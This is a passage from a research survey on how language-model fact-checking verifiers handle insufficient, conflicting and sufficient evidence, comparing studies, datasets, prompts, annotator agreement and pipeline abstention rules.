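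The verdicts were not arbitrary. Supported and refuted claims each made up 35% of the sample, so a procedure that chose between those two verdicts at random would match the reference label about 35% of the time. The four procedures matched it 63% to 81% of the time. But they could have been guided by a relevant passage, model memory or the wording of the claim, so a match doesn't show that a verdict was warranted.

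A Tribunal must quote the packet to issue a verdict, so it can't rely on memory alone, but this requirement did not prevent verdicts with no real support. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one of the substitute passages said that a statement in an unrelated news story had appeared on a prank website called React 365. Both proposing roles quoted this irrelevant passage as refuting the claim, the 9B auditor agreed, and the Tribunal returned "refuted". The 27B auditor found that the same passage neither supported nor refuted the claim, and both single judges also abstained.

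These procedures kept fewer verdicts than the worst performers in the deletion test. When given the substitute packet, the 9B judge repeated 16% of the verdicts it had reached with the annotators' evidence, the 27B judge 12%, and the two Tribunals 15% and 16%. These figures are only loosely comparable with Llama's 32% on FEVER, because the models are newer, the claims are harder to judge from memory, and a packet about other matters gives a verifier less to work with than a document about the right subject with a sentence missing.

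The larger judge declined to give a verdict more often than the smaller one, including when it had the annotators' evidence, where it missed many correct verdicts as a result. Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that their models did not distinguish between the two situations and differed mainly in how readily they gave a verdict.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a different relationship with size when models answered questions, in *Sufficient Context*. They call the retrieved text sufficient if the question could be answered from it alone. According to Pavlíček and colleagues' summary, large models tended to give wrong answers instead of abstaining when the text was insufficient, while small models abstained or erred even when it was sufficient. The two studies used different models, prompts and tasks, and Pavlíček and colleagues warn against assuming that the relationship they found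 holds generally. Their instruction requires evidence for the whole claim, which may make a model that follows instructions closely abstain more often than it would if asked a plain question.

Joren and colleagues also found that models often answered correctly without sufficient text, because they had learned the answer in training. This may help someone who only wants an answer, but in fact-checking it is a defect even when the verdict is correct, because a reader who sees "supported" beside a set of passages will assume that the passages support the claim.

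### How researchers construct missing evidence

All of these experiments depend on how the researchers produced a packet of evidence that doesn't settle the claim. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova and colleagues, 2022) had already removed parts of valid evidence to test whether fact-checking models noticed the omission. Qiu and colleagues raise the more basic problem that test items with the same NEI label can require very different abilities.

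The "not enough information" (NEI) items built from SciFact are of several kinds, while the supported and refuted claims are unchanged. The simplest kind has a fixed marker in place of the evidence. Another pairs the claim with an unrelated passage, and a third uses sentences from predictable positions in a document. The harder kinds use evidence that concerns the claim but doesn't settle it, either a "near miss" that shares many words with the claim or text from a paper cited for the claim but outside the sentences that decide it. In the library example, an empty packet would be an easy item, and a council page saying that the library reviewed its opening hours in 2024 would be a hard one.

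A verifier can answer NEI when the evidence packet is empty or the passage is off topic. Recognizing those cases doesn't help with the council page, where the verifier has to distinguish a review from a cut. If it treats shared words as support, it will answer "supported".

Qiu and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a classifier much smaller than the language models discussed so far, on one kind of NEI item at a time and tested it on the others. The table gives the F1 score on the NEI label, except in the last column, which gives the share of 54 hard, human-checked items on which the verifier answered NEI.

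| NEI items used in training | Fixed marker | Unrelated passage | Near miss | Cited but not decisive | Checked hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed marker | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Unrelated passage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 22% |
| Near miss | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 69% |
| Cited but not decisive | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 68% |

A verifier trained with the fixed marker learned only to recognise the marker. It answered "supported" on 87% of the checked hard items and "refuted" on the rest, and gave "not enough information" (NEI) an average probability of about 1%. Two other classifiers of similar design, RoBERTa and SciBERT, also fell from a perfect score on the marker to zero on the near misses and the cited passages. A verifier trained on unrelated passages did little better on the hard items. It scored nearly perfectly on unrelated passages, so testing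 it only on those would have wrongly suggested that it had mastered the label.

The collapse to zero is partly a result of the design, since a classifier trained on NEI examples that all contain one marker isn't trained to use the label anywhere else. Qiu and colleagues don't claim that the marker is realistic. The near-miss row, where scores range only from 0.56 to 0.73, shows more fairly how much harder the hard items are. Thorne and colleagues had encountered a realistic version of the same problem when they trained FEVER's classifier on random sentences.

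The tests on other datasets are narrower. On FEVER, Qiu and colleagues trained a simple word-frequency classifier on the marker, and it again scored 1.00 on the marker and zero on near misses. HoVer claims can require facts from several Wikipedia articles, so the researchers made hard items by removing one required fact. A verifier trained on the marker scored zero on these items, while one trained on items with a missing fact scored 0.84. For the claim that Brett Herron's team competes in the Pro14 and the European Rugby Champions Cup, the verifier trained on the marker gave "supported" a probability of 0.98 even though a required fact was missing. No one checked the HoVer items by hand, so removing a fact may sometimes have left enough evidence to settle the claim.

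Most verifiers in use are large language models that follow a prompt, and the objection is much weaker for them. Qwen 2.5 7B, prompted without any extra training, had an F1 on NEI of 0.85 on the easy items and 0.79 on the near misses and cited passages. It answered NEI on 96% of the checked hard items, partly because it overused the label, giving it to 45% of all test claims when 35% deserved it. After training on the marker alone, its score on the hard kinds fell to 0.05. A language model can therefore recognize insufficient evidence reasonably well at first and lose that ability through careless training data. Something similar happened when Deng and colleagues trained Llama without any NEI items.

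Some hard items are wrongly labeled "not enough information" (NEI). Two annotators checked 250 candidates that Qiu and colleagues had constructed as near misses or cited passages, and found that 14 supported the claim and 13 refuted it, so about one in nine had the wrong label. Experimenters learn more from related evidence than from empty packets, but they have to check the items by hand, whereas the labels for empty packets are certain.

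### Which results does this call into question?

The deletion test is only partly exposed to this problem. After the first deletion, the remaining sentences come from the same document and usually concern the same subject, so they are closer to Qiu and colleagues' hard items than to their easy ones. By the fourth round there may be little left to read, especially in a SciFact abstract, and NEI becomes an easy answer. The near-perfect final scores on SciFact are therefore weaker evidence of careful reading than the much lower scores after one deletion. In the first round, by contrast, the remaining evidence sometimes still justifies a verdict, which the test counts as an error. The version that Deng and colleagues trained to abstain is the most exposed, because the NEI items in both its training and its tests were made by deleting sentences in the same way.

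Qiu and colleagues left Llama 3.1 8B out of their training experiments because its F1 on NEI changed by as much as 0.22 when they reordered the three labels, compared with 0.03 for Qwen. Llama 3.1 8B also kept the most verdicts in the deletion test, and the prompt could be part of the reason.

The substitute packets of Pavlíček and colleagues are of intermediate difficulty. Their passages share words with the claim but were written about something else, so a careful reader can often decline to give a verdict based on the topic alone. The range of 7% to 14% therefore probably underestimates how often the same procedures would give a verdict on evidence closer to the claim. However, some of the verdicts may be justified, because the packets were not checked for evidence that settles the claim. If one packet in nine did settle its claim, as in Qiu and colleagues' audit, that would be about 32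 of the 300, while the four procedures each gave between 21 and 43 verdicts. The true proportion is probably lower, since Qiu and colleagues drew many of their candidates from papers cited for the claim itself.

The same study contains a harder test without substitute passages. Its 45 NEI claims came with the annotators' own evidence, which people had judged relevant but inconclusive.

| Procedure | Decided on substitute packets | Did not answer NEI on the 45 NEI claims |
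|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 14% | 27% (12 claims) |
| 27B judge | 7% | 16% (7 claims) |
| Tribunal, 9B in every role | 13% | 24% (11 claims) |
| Tribunal, 9B with a 27B auditor | 8% | 22% (10 claims) |

In every row, the rate is at least 1.8 times as high on related evidence as on unrelated evidence, as Qiu and colleagues would predict. With only 45 claims, each percentage could be off by ten points or more, and the second column includes a few replies that failed for technical reasons or answered "conflicting". The annotators' standard for "settled" may also differ from the model's. Still, the consistent direction suggests that tests using unrelated passages understate how often these procedures take a side.

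Qiu and colleagues also ran a paired test that guards against both empty packets and indiscriminate abstention. Each of 114 claims went to the verifier twice, once with the evidence that settles it and once with evidence from the same document that people had confirmed to be insufficient. The verifier passed a pair only if it gave the correct true-or-false verdict on the first packet and NEI on the second. Qwen 2.5 7B, prompted without extra training, passed 53.5% of the pairs. The passages in a pair could also differ in length and style, so some passes might rest on superficial cues. Failures are easier to interpret, because a verifier that classified both packets correctly would pass whatever their length.

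## What do models do when the evidence points both ways?

Testing how a verifier handles conflicting evidence requires claims for which people have found both support and refutation, and a verifier that can answer "conflicting". Deleting evidence can't test this, because a packet that contains both sides has no missing passage. Xu put together 285 AVeriTeC claims for this purpose: 150 labelled conflicting, 35 NEI, 50 supported and 50 refuted. The verifiers read the questions and answers that AVeriTeC's annotators had written instead of search results, so a failed search can't explain a one-sided verdict, but the error rates don't carry over to a system that does its own searching.

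One claim with conflicting evidence is that "chain migration" lets a person bring dozens of relatives to the United States. According to the evidence, nobody can directly sponsor an aunt, uncle or cousin, but a naturalised citizen can sponsor a parent, who can later sponsor the citizen's siblings. Xu gave the claim and evidence to the same panel that had judged the claim about face masks and hypoxia. The panel consists of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini and decides by majority vote. It returned "refuted" with a mean confidence of 0.91.

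The table shows how many times the panel and four newer models, each working alone, overcommitted. The last column gives their accuracy on the 100 supported and refuted claims.

| Verifier | Took a side on conflicting claims (of 150) | Took a side on NEI claims (of 35) | Correct on supported and refuted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 28 (18.7%) | 6 (17.1%) | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 (29.3%) | 3 (8.6%) | 80% |
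| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 (30.0%) | 7 (20.0%) | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 (48.0%) | 10 (28.6%) | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 (21.3%) | 7 (20.0%) | 68% |

Every verifier overcommitted on a substantial share of the conflicting claims. Mistral Small 4 did so least often of the four newer models, but it also answered "conflicting" on 18% of the one-sided claims, so part of its advantage comes from using that label more often in general. Xu turned off the newer models' step-by-step reasoning or kept it to a minimum, and the rates might differ with reasoning turned on.

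Results might also differ from one host to another. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same prompt and claims, and the two runs agreed on only 217 of 279 verdicts. The overcommitment rate on claims with conflicting evidence was 48% on one service and 39% on the other. This nine-point gap is within sampling error, but it is as large as some of the gaps between models in the table.

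Voting explains some of the panel's errors. In 14 of the 27 overcommitments with a complete set of votes, all three models chose the same side. In the other 13, one model abstained and the other two outvoted it. One such claim was that waving the British flag will lead to arrest for breach of the peace. According to the evidence, it won't, but police in Northern Ireland treat some flag displays as a public-order matter. One model answered "conflicting", but the panel returned "refuted".

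### Is the problem specific to conflict?

The panel could usually tell missing evidence from conflicting evidence. It answered "conflicting" on 116 of the 150 conflicting claims and NEI on only six. On the 35 NEI claims, it answered NEI 24 times and "conflicting" five times. Yet it took a side at about the same rate on both groups. Xu concludes that overcommitment is a general reluctance to use the abstaining labels rather than a reaction to conflict.

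AVeriTeC's development set contains only 35 NEI claims, and they support only part of this conclusion. Models overcommit on NEI claims too, since every verifier did so at least three times. But these claims are much weaker evidence on whether conflict makes the problem worse, because a single claim moves the rate by almost three points. Claude Sonnet 5's NEI rate of 20% has a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 36%, which includes its 30% rate on conflicting claims. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the interval for NEI claims ends at 22% and the one for conflicting claims begins at 23%, so it probably takes sides more often when the evidence conflicts. All four newer models had a higher rate on conflicting claims, which is some evidence against treating the two problems as one.

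Xu found the opposite pattern in a second dataset, of 250 claims from VitaminC. Xu made its 100 conflicting packets by joining a sentence that supports the claim to one that refutes it. The four newer models took a side on 24% to 38% of these. Three did so more often on the 50 NEI claims, by 4 to 20 percentage points, and the fourth did so equally often. The ranking of the models also changed, with gpt-oss-120b having the highest rate on conflicting claims in the first dataset but the lowest in this one.

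But the constructed packets are a doubtful test of conflict, as Xu acknowledges, because VitaminC's sentences come from Wikipedia pages before and after an edit. For example, cumulative sales don't fall, so a reader who saw both sentences about the Toyota Prius could work out that the higher figure is newer and correctly answer "supported". Xu has not measured how many packets can be settled this way.

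### How much depends on the prompt?

Xu's instructions steer the verifiers toward the conflicting label. They list four situations that call for it, including a claim that is literally true but leaves out important context, and warn against collapsing such a claim into "refuted". All three worked examples end in "conflicting". To measure the effect of these instructions, Xu ran the conflicting claims again with two shorter prompts. The reduced prompt keeps a definition of the conflicting label and the instruction not to collapse it. The neutral prompt only names the four labels and briefly explains each.

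| Model | Took a side, full prompt | Took a side, reduced prompt | Took a side, neutral prompt | Extra false "conflicting" labels per 100 one-sided claims, full prompt compared with neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 29% | 63% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 34% | 64% | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 62% | 63% | 2 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 47% | 59% | 15 |

With the neutral prompt, all four models took a side on about six in ten conflicting claims. The differences between them under the full prompt therefore mostly reflect how well each model followed the extra instructions. For this reason, Xu calls the full-prompt rates a lower bound. They are a lower bound on what a plainer prompt would produce, but the true rate of unwarranted verdicts could still be lower if some of the reference labels are wrong.

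Some of the increase under the neutral prompt may come from a difference in definitions. In one of the worked examples, the claim is that a country had 75,000 flu deaths in 2019 and almost none in 2020. The evidence gives 21,909 deaths for 2019 and confirms the low figure for 2020. The prompt labels this claim "conflicting" because half of it is true, but many careful readers would answer "refuted" because they count a half-false claim as false. The label's name alone doesn't show that AVeriTeC uses it for half-true and misleading claims as well as for sources that disagree. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 did about as well with the reduced prompt, which still has a definition, as with the full one, and this fits the explanation.

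The last column shows the drawback of the full prompt, which is more false "conflicting" labels. Xu describes this result inconsistently, writing in one place that these labels fall under the neutral prompt and in another that the full prompt produces fewer of them. The other figures fit the first statement. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly answered "conflicting" on 9% of one-sided claims with the full prompt, and the reported nine-point change would bring this to zero with the neutral prompt.

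On Xu's sample, the full prompt still helped more than it hurt. It prevented 51 overcommitments by GPT-5.6 Terra on 150 conflicting claims and added nine false conflicts on 100 one-sided claims. But more than half of the claims in that sample are conflicting, while AVeriTeC's full development set has only 38 conflicting claims and 427 supported or refuted ones. At the same rates, the full prompt would prevent about 13 overcommitments there and add about 38 false conflicts. The same model can overuse the rare labels on one set of claims and underuse them on another, which may be why the AVeriTeC organisers found that language models overuse these labels and Xu finds the opposite.

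The prompt also complicates the comparison with NEI claims. It gives a long argument for answering "conflicting" but describes NEI in one line, so it probably lowered the overcommitment rate more on conflicting claims than on NEI claims. Xu reports neutral-prompt results only for conflicting and one-sided claims. If the models took sides on NEI claims at similar rates under both prompts, conflict would have a large effect on how often they take sides.

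Models take a side more often when they have no label for conflicting evidence. When Claude Haiku 4.5 could choose only between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", it took a side on 84% of the conflicting claims.

### Do the models notice the conflict?

A model that takes a side may have missed the opposing evidence, or it may have seen that evidence and decided anyway. Xu tried to separate these explanations by giving each model the claim and the same evidence again in a new conversation, without verdict labels or its earlier answer. The model had to say whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and to quote a passage for each.

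Xu set conditions in advance for when the answers would count. A model had to answer yes on at least 70% of the claims it had labelled conflicting and on fewer than half of the one-sided claims it had judged correctly. There also had to be a statistically clear gap in its rate of yes answers between those one-sided claims and the ones where it had overcommitted. Mistral Small 4 and gpt-oss-120b failed the first condition, at 54% and 56%, so it remains unclear whether they notice the conflict.

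The other two models met the conditions. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict on 29 of the 44 conflicting claims where it had taken a side (66%), and Claude Sonnet 5 on 28 of 45 (62%). On one-sided claims they had judged correctly, Terra reported a conflict only 7.5% of the time and Sonnet 11.6%. So on about two thirds of their overcommitments, these models could quote evidence for both sides when asked.

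This shows that the models can find the conflict when a question directs them to it, but not that they had detected it when they gave the verdict. Another of Xu's experiments partly addresses this by having the models list the evidence for and against each claim, then give a verdict with that list available. GPT-5.6 Terra still took a side on conflicting claims in 27 cases, and in 18 of those it had listed evidence against its verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 had done so in 23 of 33 cases, and the two open models less often. The median number of opposing items was two, so they were usually more than a stray mention.

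Xu describes this as the model overriding what it has recognised. The model may instead have weighed the two sides and found one much weaker. A human fact-checker could also list two points in favour of a claim, judge them minor, and answer "refuted". Xu's prompt told the models not to do this with conflicting claims, so their verdicts at least broke an instruction. Whether the verdicts were also poor judgements depends on the evidence for each claim.

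Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ECon*, had already found a gap in older models between detecting a conflict and acting on it. They used a language model to write passages supporting different answers to the same question, then asked other models whether pairs of passages conflicted. When Claude 3 Sonnet reported a conflict between single-sentence passages, it was right 97% of the time, and it caught 73% of the conflicts. GPT-4 was right 92% of the time and caught 66%. Small conflicts were harder to detect. When each passage contained four facts, GPT-4 detected 71% of conflicts if one fact differed and 98% if two did.

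The researchers then gave two Claude 3 models 120 questions, each with a pair of conflicting passages, and sorted the responses by hand. Claude 3 Sonnet chose one answer without a reasonable explanation in 24% of its responses, and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku did so in 38%. Both did this more often when one of the conflicting answers matched the answer they had given without any evidence. For Haiku, the rate was 46% when there was a match and 35% when there wasn't. A model's memory therefore seems to influence which side it takes, although the subsets are small and the models are now old.

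Detection has improved since then. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare a claim with one document at a time and mark each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A fixed rule then reported a conflict if at least one document supported the claim and at least one contradicted it. On 2,293 test items, this procedure found 90% of the conflicts and correctly reported no conflict in 98% of the rest. The model never had to weigh the documents against each other, which may partly explain the high scores.

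Models still gloss over many conflicts in their written answers. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B 100 contested questions, along with web pages that disagreed about the answers. Depending on the model and prompt, 50% to 56% of the statements in the models' answers were supported by some pages and contradicted by others. Asking the models for balance changed this share by only a few percentage points, and one such prompt made Qwen's answers slightly worse.

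On average, only 14% to 19% of the pages that bore on a statement contradicted it, so the models were mostly following the majority of their sources. The contradictions therefore don't mean that half of the statements were unreasonable. Scoring statements separately may also penalise an answer that gives opposing views in consecutive sentences.

### Would people agree that the evidence conflicts?

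The biggest weakness of Xu's results is that nobody has confirmed the reference labels. AVeriTeC's annotators reached a kappa of 0.619 across all four labels, which is fairly good on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But most of the claims are supported or refuted, and the annotators could have agreed on those while often disagreeing about the few conflicting ones. No agreement figure exists for the conflicting label alone.

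Xu planned an independent review of the labels but completed only a trial round, in which two reviewers judged the same 20 claims using a written rubric with five possible answers. They agreed on 10 claims (kappa = 0.349). Xu then reduced their answers to the distinction that matters most here, whether the conflict should stand or the evidence allows a verdict. This raised agreement to 15 claims, but one reviewer thought the conflict should stand for three claims, and the other thought so for two different ones.

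Kappa for this distinction was −0.136, slightly worse than chance. One reviewer judged that the conflict should stand in 15% of cases, and the other in 10%. Two people answering at random at those rates would agree 78% of the time (0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10), and the reviewers agreed 75% of the time. After discussing the five disputed claims, they kept one as a real conflict. If the 20 claims resembled Xu's full sample, where more than half carry the conflicting label, the reviewers confirmed very few of those labels. But 20 claims are too few for an estimate, and Xu doesn't offer one.

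Some of the difficulty comes from the claims themselves. One person read the same 20 claims without their evidence and found nine too vague to tell exactly what would make them true. Four of these gave no time period, and four used words such as "secure" or "unfair" without a standard for judging them. Two readers can understand the evidence for such a claim in the same way and still give different verdicts.

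AVeriTeC's procedure partly protects against this. When two annotators disagreed about a claim, Schlichtkrull and colleagues had another annotator add or change evidence until a new reader would reach a conclusive verdict. The final packets should therefore be clearer than the annotators' first attempts. But independent readers might still not choose "conflicting", and the disagreement between Xu's reviewers suggests that they often wouldn't.

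One of Xu's results depends less on the labels. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 took a side on 29 and 28 of the 150 conflicting claims (19% each) even though they could quote evidence for both sides. Few one-sided claims mislabeled as conflicting would end up in this group, because both models rarely reported a conflict on one-sided claims. The 19% figure is therefore probably a better estimate of how often they pass over a conflict under the full prompt than the headline rates of about 30%. It still doesn't show that "conflicting" was the best verdict.

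People also disagree about evidence in datasets unrelated to AVeriTeC. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) built the first version of the dataset now called AmbiFC by turning yes-or-no search queries into about 11,000 claims and having annotators compare them with sections of Wikipedia articles. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.361, though it rose to 0.522 for article introductions. Annotators split between support and refutation on about 6,200 sections, and between one of those verdicts and "neutral" on about 31,000. They therefore disagreed far more often about whether a passage settles a claim than about which way it points. A verifier also has to judge whether the evidence settles a claim when it decides whether to abstain.

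More annotators would not necessarily resolve this. Xu cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found that people's disagreements about what a text implies persist as researchers collect more ratings and vary the context. They argue for scoring models against the range of human judgements instead of a single label. A model that answers "refuted" on the face-mask claim would then earn partial credit if some readers gave the same answer.

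*VERISCORE* (2024) presents a method for checking long answers against search results. In its human study, annotators failed to agree fully on nine items. Some disagreements came from mistakes, such as misreading a name. In others, the annotators differed over whether evidence that something "could" happen supports a claim that it "can", or whether to accept support that requires an intermediate step of reasoning.

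Researchers also draw the boundaries between labels differently. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) uses "not enough evidence" when all the evidence is irrelevant or when it is contradictory in intricate ways, so an answer that Xu would count as the wrong kind of abstention is correct there. Datasets built to test conflicting evidence also contain labeling errors. Liu and colleagues examined 50 cases in which Gemini's reading of a document differed from the reference label. They judged the label wrong in 28, often because the reference answer was out of date. In 11 others, the document contradicted itself. For example, one article said that cats may be able to read human emotions and then concluded that no evidence shows they can.

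### When should a verifier pick a side?

Xu counts any true-or-false verdict on a conflicting claim as an error, but other researchers want models to resolve conflicts. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) presents questions with both text and entries from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. One source is deliberately made partly wrong, and the model is supposed to exclude the misleading evidence and give the single correct answer, so a response that only reported the conflict would fail.

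*Entailed Opinion Matters* (Kumar, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that is also designed to give one verdict. A language model sorts the evidence into supporting and refuting sentences and writes a short justification for each side. A smaller classifier then reads both and chooses a label. On one dataset of fact-checked claims, the system's macro-F1 was 0.88, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier system, and scores fell when the researchers removed either justification. Setting out both sides can therefore improve verdicts as well as increase abstentions. But when a claim had no evidence for one side, the language model wrote that side's justification from memory. The classifier could then receive opposing arguments about a claim whose evidence all pointed one way, with nothing to show the classifier or a reader that one argument had no source.

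Cheng and colleagues prefer that a model report the conflict and either decline to answer or present both answers, leaving the decision to the user. They consider it risky for a model to choose the source it finds more reliable, because that judgment depends on the model's own knowledge, which may be biased. This seems too strict when the evidence provided includes a reason to trust one source more, such as a newspaper's correction of its own story.

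Much of the disagreement comes from how the experiments create conflicts. When researchers plant a false passage, they know which side is right, but the passages given to the model may not show it. The model can then find the correct answer only through memory or luck, and the evidence would not support its verdict. If the passages have dates, or describe different places or groups, the model can often resolve the conflict from the evidence alone. Reporting a conflict in those cases would mean that it had read the passages carelessly.

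Human annotators resolve many conflicts by using the context to see how the sentences fit together. Among the search-query claims of Thorne and colleagues, 23% of the sections that refute a claim and 11% of those that support one contain both supporting and refuting sentences. Annotators still gave each section one verdict. A verifier that answered "conflicting" whenever it found both kinds of sentence would get these sections wrong.

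In the same dataset, 15% of claims have one section that supports them and another that refutes them, usually because the answer depends on place or time. The claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true in Britain and false in the United States. The sources don't contradict each other, and no further evidence would settle the claim, because it doesn't name a country. "Conflicting" is the closest of the four labels, but a more useful answer would give the age for each country.

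The face-mask claim has a similar gap, since it doesn't say who is wearing the mask or for how long. The panel's "refuted" label misleads readers with lung disease, who are also the most likely to be harmed by the missing qualification. A verifier could serve both them and healthy readers by answering "refuted for healthy people" and adding the exception, but none of AVeriTeC's four labels allows this.

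## When do models decline although the evidence is sufficient?

Verifiers also make the opposite error and answer NEI when the packet contains the evidence that settled the claim for the annotators. Pavlíček and colleagues measured this on the same 300 AVeriTeC claims for which they built substitute packets. In this condition, each packet held the annotators' questions and answers, usually padded to eight passages with material written for other claims. Four open models each judged the packets alone, using the same prompt. The table shows how many claims each model gave the reference label.

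| Judge | Supported (of 105) | Refuted (of 105) | NEI (of 45) | Conflicting (of 45) | All (of 300) | Answers other than NEI | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72 | 74 | 33 | 7 | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 44 | 73 | 38 | 1 | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 76 | 36 | 1 | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 19 | 38 | 42 | 0 | 99 | 79 | 72% |

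The 27B Qwen judge got 30 fewer claims right than the 9B Qwen judge because it answered NEI more often, on 151 claims compared with 93. Nearly all of the drop was on supported claims, 59 of which the 27B judge labelled NEI.

Whether the larger judge is worse depends on how heavily a wrong verdict is penalized relative to declining. If "conflicting" counts as an answer, as in the last two columns, the 27B judge gave 57 fewer answers than the 9B judge, with 35 fewer right ones and 22 fewer wrong ones. Under Chow's penalties, it does better than the 9B judge when the penalty for declining is less than 22/57, or about 0.39, of the penalty for a wrong verdict. Below about 0.19, withholding every verdict would incur a smaller total penalty than using any of the four judges, since even the most reliable one is wrong in 19% of its answers. Between those two values the 27B judge is the best of the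 four, although it is ten points behind on plain accuracy.

The prompt allows a judge to answer "supported" only if the passages establish the whole claim, but "refuted" if even one passage contradicts any material part of it. A model that applies this rule literally will decline on supported claims when the evidence has small gaps, but will still identify most refuted claims. The 27B judge and Gemma showed this pattern. Nemotron also missed 67 of the 105 refuted claims, so the difference in standards can't fully explain its results.

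One claim names two men who threw bacon at a mosque and says that they received eight months in jail. The annotators' answer gives the jail sentence but calls the men only "the pair". The 9B judge called this a minor gap and answered "supported", which matches the reference label. The 27B judge and Gemma answered NEI because nothing in the packet tied those names to the event. NEI is at least defensible based on the packet alone. The packets contain the annotators' answers but not the pages they read, so a detail that was plain on the page may be missing.

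### Abstentions that a program imposes

In their pipeline study, Pavlíček and colleagues could distinguish the judge's own NEI verdicts from those a program substituted. They ran the 9B judge on 293 claims, 100 from FEVER, 93 from its adversarial follow-up FEVER 2.0 and 100 from AVeriTeC. To avoid failed searches, they first searched small stores built from the annotators' evidence, with about 50 Wikipedia passages for each FEVER dataset and one to ten questions and answers for each AVeriTeC claim. A single search put the complete reference evidence into the packet for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

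Thirty-four supported or refuted claims ended as "not enough information" (NEI), although the packet contained the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge itself answered NEI for 15 of those 33. For the other 18, it gave a different verdict, which the program replaced with NEI.

The program's rules compare the judge's verdict with its marks and its estimate of coverage. The program also runs an attribution review when the claim contains a reporting expression such as "said", "declared" or "according to". In this review, a second model call checks whether the passages establish who made the statement, what it was and when, and it can withhold the verdict. The table shows what the rules did across all 293 claims. The coverage rule never fired in this run.

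| Rule | Verdicts replaced by NEI | Verdict had been right | NEI was right | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks must match the verdict | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Marks on both sides require "conflicting", and the reverse | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attribution review | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

On AVeriTeC, the rules reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100, one fewer than always answering "refuted" would get. On the two Wikipedia datasets combined, they added one correct verdict. The loss on AVeriTeC was at least six verdicts in the other search set-ups too. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the loss, because both counts come from the same replies.

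The attribution review caused most of the unnecessary abstentions, some of them because its trigger was crude. A claim that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by a certain date went to review because of the word "declared". The review then withheld a correct refutation, although according to one passage there were no confirmed cases on that date. Another claim, about the share of revenue that "goes to states", went to review because the program misclassified "states" as a verb.

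The rule about matching marks failed differently. Five of the 33 cases repeat the Labor Day error, in which the judge's verdict contradicted its own marks. The program would have been right all five times if it had taken the verdict from the marks instead of abstaining. In two other cases, two passages together established a claim, but the judge marked each as partial support, and the program abstained because no single passage supported the claim. The team's Tribunal also has strict rules, and all of its versions abstained on a claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, although the packet gave three figures between 8% and 11%.

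The judge's own 15 abstentions look more like disagreements about how much proof is needed. Claude, Anthropic's language model, categorized them from the judge's replies, and no person checked the categories, so the details are tentative. On AVeriTeC, half of the eight cases involve claims that, according to the evidence, came from satirical or fabricated news. The annotators treated this as refutation, but the judge answered that the evidence didn't address the event itself. The other half need an extra step, such as dividing one stated count by another. On the Wikipedia datasets, the judge wouldn't infer that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* isn't a horror film from a sentence calling it science fiction. A film can be both, just as Shakira can hold two citizenships, so the judge's answer arguably fits FEVER's guidelines better than the reference label does.

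### The same packets, ten judges

Ten judges also received the same fixed set of packets for the 293 claims. The table shows how many of the 215 supported and refuted claims ended as NEI.

| Judge | Judge answered NEI | Program substituted NEI | Total | AVeriTeC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 7 | 10 | 17 | 72% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 20 | 8 | 28 | 66% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 | 10 | 37 | 68% |
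| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 32 | 8 | 40 | 48% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 39 | 4 | 43 | 60% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 35 | 9 | 44 | 64% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 43 | 7 | 50 | 60% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55 | 5 | 60 | 56% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 21 | 75 | 54% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 79 | 3 | 82 | 53% |

All ten judges declined some settled claims. For nine of them, most of these abstentions came from the judge's own answers. The exception is the 9B model on which the team developed its system. Across the ten judges, the rules removed 57 correct verdicts and produced 22 correct abstentions, in a run that predates the attribution review. The rules hurt Muse Glimmer most, because it often answered "supported" while reporting incomplete coverage.

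Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether these packets held the complete evidence, so the totals may include abstentions where the evidence was insufficient. The abstentions cluster on certain claims, with at least seven judges declining on 26 of the 215 claims and none declining on 76. Those 26 claims may have incomplete packets or labels that rest on a generous inference, or they may be hard for all current models of this size.

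### From fifty passages to twenty million

When the team replaced the small stores with full source collections, the pipeline's overall accuracy fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. The full collection for FEVER and FEVER 2.0 was a complete snapshot of Wikipedia, split into 20.8 million passages. For AVeriTeC, it was the archived web pages collected for each claim. The 9B judge, the prompt, the rules and the limit on packet size stayed the same. The table splits the correct verdicts into those on supported or refuted claims and those on NEI claims.

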